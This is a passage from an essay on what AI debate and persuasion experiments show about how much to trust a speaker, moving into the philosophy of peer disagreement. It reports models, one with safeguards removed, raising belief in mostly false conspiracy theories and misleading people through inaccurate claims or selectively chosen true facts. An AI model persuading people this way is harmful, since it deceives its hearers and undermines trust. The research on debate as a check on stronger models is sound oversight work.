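| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups, although for sceptical judges its advantage over the lone adviser could be due to chance. Mainstream judges who started with the right answer gave it up about 60% of the time when the lone adviser argued against it.

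The judges' confidence was also less reliable after they heard one adviser. Its average squared error was 0.335, compared with 0.231 after a debate. A judge who always said 50% would have scored 0.25.

The lone adviser was at a disadvantage because it argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in about 84% of sessions when it argued for the right answer and 37% when it didn't. At those rates, an adviser that argued for the right answer about 70% of the time would have matched the debate, and a more reliable one would have done better. Debate is therefore most useful to a judge who has no good reason to trust either speaker.

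### Lacking a text and lacking skill

In several earlier experiments, the judge answered questions about a passage that only the debaters could read. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews this work and notes that debate can beat a lone adviser here, but that its advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too.

When the debaters can read a passage that the judge can't, the judge lacks evidence, and debate is well suited to supplying it. Each debater gains by quoting whatever the other left out, and the judge can understand a quotation without help. If the judge can also read the passage but still can't work out the answer, the difficulty is in inference. The debaters then have to break their reasoning into steps that the judge can check.

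Elasky and colleagues studied gaps of this second kind, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong AI model proposed a solution, and a critic said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its own solution without a critic, so no model had to argue for an answer it rejected. The researchers scored judges on how well they recognised both right and wrong solutions.

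Adding a critic raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of the five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Among the correct verdicts reviewed, one of these two judges did its own checking in 82% when it heard only the proposer, but in 31% when it also heard a critic, so it was treating the critic's argument as testimony. Five pairs are too few to separate the effect of a better critic from that of a more careful judge.

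Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. This suggests that, on problems like these, a judge needs one good objection more than a long exchange.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI judges on little-known scientific and technological topics. In five experiments with 507 people, roughly half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic, such as thinking that supersonic airliners never existed. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the arguments. Accuracy went from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, and from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who heard a single adviser.

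That gain is less impressive than it looks, because these judges started below 50% and would have risen to about 50% by guessing at random after the debate. Accuracy rose more, from 45.8% to 65.3%, when groups voted after reading a debate and more confident members' votes counted for more. Discussing the debate with each other did not make people more accurate.

Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance.

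Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information, and less when it has to change an existing belief. The larger AI models had probably met the relevant facts in training, so they had less to learn than the people. The study therefore doesn't show that people are better judges. Even after its apparent decline, Claude Sonnet 4 was right far more often than the people who read the debates.

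### Moving people towards true and false beliefs

Most people who ask an AI system a question hear only one side. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Under average conditions, a conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the model's side on a 100-point scale. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, around 40% of the effect remained.

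The models were most persuasive when they presented many apparent facts. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But asking for more facts made the claims less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to argue with information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift people's views by 15.9 points, but that about 30% of the claims would be inaccurate, instead of the usual 16%.

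Telling a model to invent evidence made it no more convincing, so the false claims don't seem to have been more persuasive than the true ones. More likely, hearers responded to the amount of evidence and couldn't tell which of it was false.

Many conspiracy theories can be scored as true or false, unlike many political opinions. In 2024, Thomas Costello and two co-authors found that talking with GPT-4 lastingly reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Good arguments seemed able to persuade people often thought to be beyond persuasion. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues then tested whether AI could also increase belief in conspiracy theories, in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a theory they were unsure about, and a model argued either for or against it. Fact-checking classified 91% of the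 theories in the first three experiments as false.

In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against a theory and raised it by 13.6 when it argued for one. The difference could be due to chance. Participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger, and their trust in AI rose more after hearing them. But large shifts were more common when the model argued for the truth, with 16% of people moving at least 40 points when it argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued for one.

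Telling the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate information made a large difference. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points but raised it by only 4.6, partly because it sometimes ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to defend. When it did defend the theory, it could still mislead people by choosing true facts that gave a false impression, and a hearer would not discover this by checking each fact.

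The effects were also easy to reverse. When participants had a second conversation in which the model corrected its false claims, their belief fell below its starting level. But someone has to give the correction. In the last experiment, three of four newer models raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to promote a theory. The fourth, GPT-5.2, mostly refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points.

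People remain persuadable when they have money at stake. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid participants for correct answers to a quiz with two options per question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Participants chose the answer it promoted 88.6% of the time when that answer was right and 45.7% when it was wrong. For human persuaders, who were paid for success, the rates were 85.1% and 35.4%.

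In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4.5 was no more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong. They gave 123 students a set of reasoning questions, then had GPT-4.5 argue against each student's answer to a question the student had been unsure about. The model changed the student's answer 76% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. The students' average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

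### What being persuaded is worth as evidence

These experiments let us estimate how much a hearer should conclude from finding an argument convincing. In the table, the likelihood ratio is the first percentage divided by the second.

| Speaker | Hearers who sided with the speaker when it was right | Hearers who sided with the speaker when it was wrong | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, contradicting a judge about COVID-19 | 75% | 51% | 1.5 |
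| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the quiz | 89% | 46% | 1.9 |
| Paid human, in the quiz | 85% | 35% | 2.4 |
| GPT-4.5, contradicting a student | 76% | 82% | 0.9 |

These ratios are all small. With a ratio of 1.5, a listener who started 50% confident should move only to 60%. The quiz figures probably overstate the value of being persuaded, because they include people who would have chosen the same answer anyway. Claude was more persuasive than the paid humans, but its lead was larger for wrong answers than for right ones, so agreeing with Claude was weaker evidence that an answer was right than agreeing with a paid human.

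The ratios measure only the effect of the arguments, because the researchers assigned each speaker a side. Outside an experiment, speakers often choose the side they think is right, and a reliable speaker's choice can be strong evidence. If an honest adviser is right 90% of the time, the hearer should rely on that record, and finding the adviser's case convincing adds little further evidence.

Judges who hear both sides are better at changing wrong answers while keeping right ones. In Rahman and colleagues' debates, about 45% of judges who started with the wrong answer changed it, compared with 15% of those who started with the right one, a ratio of about 3. With a lone adviser, the figures were 46% and 31%, a ratio of 1.5.

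Hearers can also learn which speakers to trust, but they need to find out who was right. Jones and colleagues report that when people saw the correct answer after each conversation, an adviser that had always been right went on to persuade them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong, 21%. Without that feedback, the adviser that had always been right persuaded people 38% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong, 48%.

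## What one highly capable reasoner can learn from another's belief

The hearers in those experiments mostly couldn't work out the answer themselves, so it mattered a great deal who was speaking. It should matter less to someone who can follow the whole argument. Suppose two experienced pathologists, Ines and Paul, are deciding whether a tumour is malignant. Ines has seen and understood all of Paul's slides, test results and written reasoning. It isn't obvious that she should also care what he concluded.

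### When the argument makes the speaker irrelevant

Paul's opinion is evidence about the tumour only because the tumour affects what is on the slides, and the slides affect his opinion. If Ines hasn't seen the slides, she can infer something about them from what he thinks. Once she has seen them, she no longer needs to. The slides then screen off his opinion, meaning that they make it irrelevant:

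P(malignant | slides, Paul's opinion) = P(malignant | slides)

In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, Kelly compares this to car insurance. Teenagers drive more recklessly than other people on average, so an insurer has reason to ask a driver's age. If the insurer already knew exactly how recklessly a teenager drove, the driver's age would add nothing, and charging extra for it would count the same risk twice.

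Once Ines has examined the slides, she learns nothing more from Paul's opinion, but if she started with his opinion, she would still learn a lot from the slides. A sufficiently good argument should therefore persuade her equally whether it comes from Paul or from a student.

Kelly adds that when Paul lists his reasons for calling the tumour malignant, he lists features of the slides, not his own belief, so it would be odd for Ines to count his belief among her reasons. Kelly treats this as a difficulty for the view that Paul's belief is evidence for Ines, but not a decisive one.

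Kelly also imagines a philosophical question on which experts are evenly split until a tyrant kills everyone on one side. The survivors' consensus is no evidence that they are right. He then imagines a world with no tyrant, where everyone who has studied the question just happens to find the same side more convincing. The arguments are the same as in our divided world, so he doubts that a student there should reach a different conclusion from a student here. This is harder to accept, because Kelly stipulates that the consensus is an accident, but the student wouldn't know that. If hundreds of careful people had weighed the same arguments separately and all disagreed with her, she would have good reason to suspect that she had missed something.

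### Whether a judgment adds to the evidence behind it

The equation assumes that Ines has everything that influenced Paul's opinion and that she interprets it correctly. Philosophers have mostly argued about the second assumption.

Suppose a rational person looks at some evidence, judges that a claim is true, and notices having made that judgment. Rational people tend to be right, so the judgment itself looks like a reason to believe the claim. *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?* (Weatherson 2009) considers how many pieces of evidence this person now has. The evidence and the judgment might both count, the evidence might screen off the judgment, as in the argument about Paul, or the judgment might screen off the evidence. On this last view, the evidence adds nothing once it has led to a judgment, just as fingerprints that place a suspect at the scene add nothing once a detective is certain the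 suspect was there.

Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, argues that a regress follows if a person's judgment replaces the evidence it is based on. The person can make a second judgment based on the first, and the second should then replace the first. A third should replace the second, and so on, until no evidence is left.

One way to stop the regress is to allow only judgments that a person would still endorse after learning that they had made them. Weatherson replies with a baseball fan who is slightly overconfident and knows it. When the fan's credence that a team will win is x, the right credence is

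x + sin(2πx)/50

A fan who is 75% confident that the home team will win should therefore be 73% confident. The formula leaves only credences of 0, 50% and 100% unchanged, so the fan could settle only on one of those. But if the home team is much stronger, the sensible credence is between 50% and 100%.

Weatherson thinks that evidence screens off the judgments people base on it. If someone knows that a basket holds two apples, two oranges and no other fruit, they should believe that it holds four pieces of fruit, even if they have made mistakes with simple sums before. This is convincing for two plus two but less so for a difficult slide, because a mistaken reading could seem to Ines exactly like a correct one. The regress is a good reason not to discard the evidence after making a judgment, but she can keep the slides as evidence and still treat her past errors as relevant.

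The equation holds exactly for a perfect Bayesian, who is certain of everything that follows from the evidence. But Ines is fallible, so she can use Paul's opinion as a second reading of the same slides.

### What is left to learn

Paul may also have evidence that he hasn't managed to share. The reasons people give are often only a small part of what convinced them. After 30 years of looking at slides, Paul may recognise a malignant pattern without being able to explain how. His opinion would then still be what Kelly calls a proxy for evidence, in this case evidence that Ines hasn't seen.

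One reasoner may also have looked for evidence that the other hasn't looked for. Suppose a mathematician is 90% sure that a conjecture is true. A colleague has run a computer search that had a 50% chance of finding a counterexample if there was one, and it found nothing. The odds double from 9:1 to 18:1, so the mathematician should now be about 95% sure. Either could have run this search, but only the colleague did. An experienced speaker is also more likely to have come across any evidence against an argument, which is a reason to trust the argument slightly more than if a novice had made it.

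A search can be useful even when a much weaker reasoner runs it, since the mathematician could check any counterexample it found.

Even if Ines and Paul have the same evidence and have run the same searches, each can still check the other for mistakes. Suppose each is right about 99% of yes-or-no questions. How much they learn by agreeing depends on whether they tend to make the same mistakes. The table shows what would happen over a million questions in two cases. In one, their errors are independent. In the other, half of each person's errors have a cause that always misleads both of them, such as a mistake in a textbook they both used.

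| | Independent errors | Half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 980,100 | 985,025 |
| Both wrong | 100 | 5,025 |
| They disagree | 19,800 | 9,950 |
| Chance of being right when they agree | 99.99% | 99.5% |

Agreement reduces the chance of a mistake from one in 100 to about one in 10,000 if errors are independent, but only to about one in 200 with the shared cause. Agreement from eight more colleagues who had used the same textbook would leave confidence at about 99.5%. One colleague who had trained elsewhere would be far more useful.

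Disagreement is more informative than agreement here. A reasoner who is 99% sure should drop to 50% when an equally reliable one gives the opposite answer, and both then know that one of them has made a mistake. Disagreement exposes 99% of each reasoner's mistakes if their errors are independent, but just under half with the shared cause.

A strong reasoner also learns a little from a weaker one whose errors are independent of its own. If Ines is right 99% of the time and a trainee 70%, she should be about 99.6% confident when the trainee agrees with her and 97.7% when the trainee disagrees.

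### How far to move when someone disagrees

Elga counts two people as peers on a question if they are equally likely to be right when they disagree about it. He defends the equal weight view, on which a person who learns that a peer disagrees should not consider themselves more likely than the peer to be right.

Elga's main argument concerns two friends who watch a long series of horse races and never learn the results. Each initially thinks the other is an equally good judge. Suppose one of them could reasonably be 70% confident of being right whenever they disagreed about the winner. After many disagreements, this friend would be almost certain of being the better judge, without having checked a single result. Elga finds this absurd, and it would be just as absurd if the friend really were the better judge.

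The view also covers people of unequal ability. In Elga's general version, someone's confidence after a disagreement should match the chance they would have given themselves, before thinking about the question, of being right in such a disagreement. If one reasoner is right 99% of the time and another 90%, with independent errors, the first will be right in about 92% of their disagreements. After a disagreement, both should therefore be about 92% confident in the stronger reasoner's answer.

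What they know about the particular disagreement matters too. Elga borrows Christensen's example of two friends who split a modest restaurant bill, where one calculates each share as $28 and the other as $280. The friend who got $28 can be confident, because anyone would have said beforehand that an absurd-looking answer is probably wrong.

Giving opinions equal weight is therefore different from averaging them. In *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?*, Jehle and Fitelson find that the most obvious ways of stating the view in Bayesian terms are untenable. For example, if two people are each 99% confident, averaging gives 99%, even when their agreement justifies 99.99%.

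In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly (2011) objects that the equal weight view makes the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose two peers have the same evidence, which supports giving a hypothesis 20%, but one gives it 80% and the other gives it 20%. According to the equal weight view, as Kelly reads it, both should move to 50%, and they would have to do the same if the evidence supported 80%. In another case, the evidence supports 30%, but one person misreads it and says 70%, and the other misreads it even more badly and says 90%. They split the difference at 80%. On the equal weight view, their shared belief is then reasonable, even though it results from two mistakes.

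Kelly's alternative is a total-evidence view, on which the original evidence still counts alongside the two opinions. The person who assessed that evidence correctly should usually change their opinion less than the person who didn't.

Kelly agrees that when abilities differ, a hearer should give considerable weight to someone better placed to judge. But a stronger reasoner who has misread the evidence should correct the mistake rather than just shift slightly towards a weaker reasoner who happened to read it properly.

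The stronger reasoner should surely do this, but they may have no way of knowing that they made the mistake. Kelly's view is better at describing who has reasoned well, and Elga's is easier to follow for someone who doesn't know whether they have. Ines can also use both. After a disagreement, she can lower her confidence as Elga recommends, then look at the slides again to find out whether the evidence supports her.

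Weatherson first raised a further problem for the equal weight view in 2007. Philosophers who seem to be peers disagree about the view itself, so its supporters should apparently be no more than 50% confident in it. Elga later suggested that people should give way on ordinary questions but not on how to respond to disagreement. Weatherson objects that someone who knows a basket contains two apples and two oranges has a better claim to stand firm than a philosopher with a complicated theory of disagreement.

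Elga also has to explain why the equal weight view doesn't require people to give up nearly all their political opinions just because they know intelligent people who disagree. He describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she doesn't count her as a peer on abortion. If Ann set the related questions aside, she would have hardly anything left to judge Beth by, and the view would give her no definite guidance. Elga accepts this, but it makes the view least helpful for the deepest disagreements.

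### When two heads are worse than one

Experiments with pairs of people show what can go wrong when nobody knows who is the better judge. In *Optimally interacting minds* (2010), Bahador Bahrami and colleagues had pairs judge faint visual signals. *Joint perceptual decision-making* describes the set-up, in which two people at separate screens saw the same two displays for 85 milliseconds each. Each display contained six striped patches, and in one display a single patch had slightly stronger contrast. Each person said which display contained that patch. If they disagreed, they discussed it for as long as they liked and gave a joint answer.

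When the two people had nearly equal eyesight for the task, the pair did better than either member alone, even when nobody told them which answers were right. When their eyesight was very different, the pair did worse than its better member.

Bahrami and colleagues explained this with a model in which each person communicates only a level of confidence. In the model, confidence is the size of the difference a person seems to see, divided by the amount of noise in that person's vision. The pair adds the two confidence levels, counting them as positive for one display and negative for the other, and chooses accordingly. If a person's sensitivity s is one divided by their noise, the true signal contributes in proportion to s₁ + s₂. Each confidence level has one unit of noise, and two independent units add up to √2, so the pair's sensitivity is

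(s₁ + s₂)/√2

This exceeds s₁, the stronger member's sensitivity, only if s₂ is more than √2 − 1, or about 41%, of s₁. *A new measure of group decision-making efficiency* reports that pairs in the experiment also benefited only if the weaker member had at least about 40% of the stronger one's sensitivity.

A partner with poor eyesight does harm because the pair can't tell whether that person's confidence comes from seeing a large difference or from having little noise. Suppose the better observer sees a difference of 1 unit in favour of the first display, with a noise of 1. The other sees a difference of 6 units in favour of the second, with a noise of 5. Confidence is the difference divided by the noise, so their confidence levels are 1 and 1.2, and the pair chooses the second display. If they knew both the difference and the noise, they would divide each difference by the square of its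 noise, get 1 and 0.24, and choose the first display.

With this ideal weighting, the pair's sensitivity would be √(s₁² + s₂²), which is never below the better member's. The table compares the two methods, with the better member's sensitivity set to 1.

| Weaker member's sensitivity | Pair that shares confidence | Pair with ideal weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.22 |
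| 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| 0.20 | 0.85 | 1.02 |

People apparently find it hard to weight opinions by ability, even when they know that abilities differ. Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015), in *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*, studied pairs in Denmark, Iran and China. In all three countries, people gave their own and their partner's opinions nearly equal weight, however much their abilities differed. They still did so when the researchers told them how large the gap was or paid them for accurate joint decisions.

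This bias can make a pair less accurate than its better member. If Ines and the trainee tossed a coin whenever they disagreed, they would be right 84.5% of the time, compared with 99% for Ines alone. *Making better decisions in groups* suggests that people may treat each other as equals to avoid conflict or to share responsibility for hard decisions. It adds that members of small groups tend to match each other's expressed confidence, which makes it harder to tell who is more able.

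Elga's rule, applied properly, would prevent this, because it weights each opinion according to how likely its holder is to be right. The people in these experiments also had little to discuss except how sure they were, because they saw a patch for 85 milliseconds and could not show a partner what it had looked like. Ines, by contrast, can show the trainee the feature that convinced her.

### The dispute over the abc conjecture

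Even experts who can exchange full arguments sometimes fail to agree. The abc conjecture concerns positive whole numbers that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. The product of the distinct primes that divide a, b or c is usually larger than c. For 5 + 16 = 21 it is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, but for 3 + 125 = 128 it is only 30. According to the conjecture, for any fixed power greater than 1, c exceeds the product raised to that power in only finitely many cases.

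In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four long papers that he said proved the abc conjecture. They relied on a theory he had developed largely alone, and few other mathematicians could follow it. In March 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two German experts in related fields, spent several days in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi.

They concentrated on one step, Corollary 3.12 of the third paper. The theory uses many copies of the same mathematical objects and compares them in unusual ways. Scholze and Stix argued that one could treat the copies as identical without losing anything essential, and that if one then tracked the comparisons consistently, the inequality meant to prove the conjecture was no longer useful. Mochizuki answered that the copies had to stay distinct, and that Scholze and Stix had refuted a simplified theory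 that wasn't his. Each side wrote a report after the meeting, but neither persuaded the other.

Each side had the other's arguments in writing, and both could follow a proof as well as almost anyone alive. According to the screening argument, it should hardly have mattered who was speaking. But they couldn't agree on what the argument was, because they disagreed about whether the simplified version left out anything important. Their situation was like Ann and Beth's. To someone who thinks the copies matter, a critic who treats them as identical is giving evidence of a basic misunderstanding, and so no longer looks like a peer on this question.

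Most other mathematicians couldn't judge the step and had to go back to weighing the opinions of experts. Before the meeting, several people had separately reported getting stuck at Corollary 3.12, which suggested a gap. In the proof's favor, a journal accepted the papers after a long review and published them in 2021. Mochizuki was its chief editor, though he took no part in the decision.

At the end of 2025, neither side had conceded, and most number theorists outside Mochizuki's circle did not accept the proof. Mochizuki had by then expressed interest in translating his theory into Lean. If a Lean proof of the abc conjecture passed the checkers, it would settle whether the conjecture is true, since the conjecture takes only a few lines to state and both sides agree on what it means. A failed translation would settle much less, because Mochizuki could say that the code oversimplified the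 theory, as he said his visitors had.
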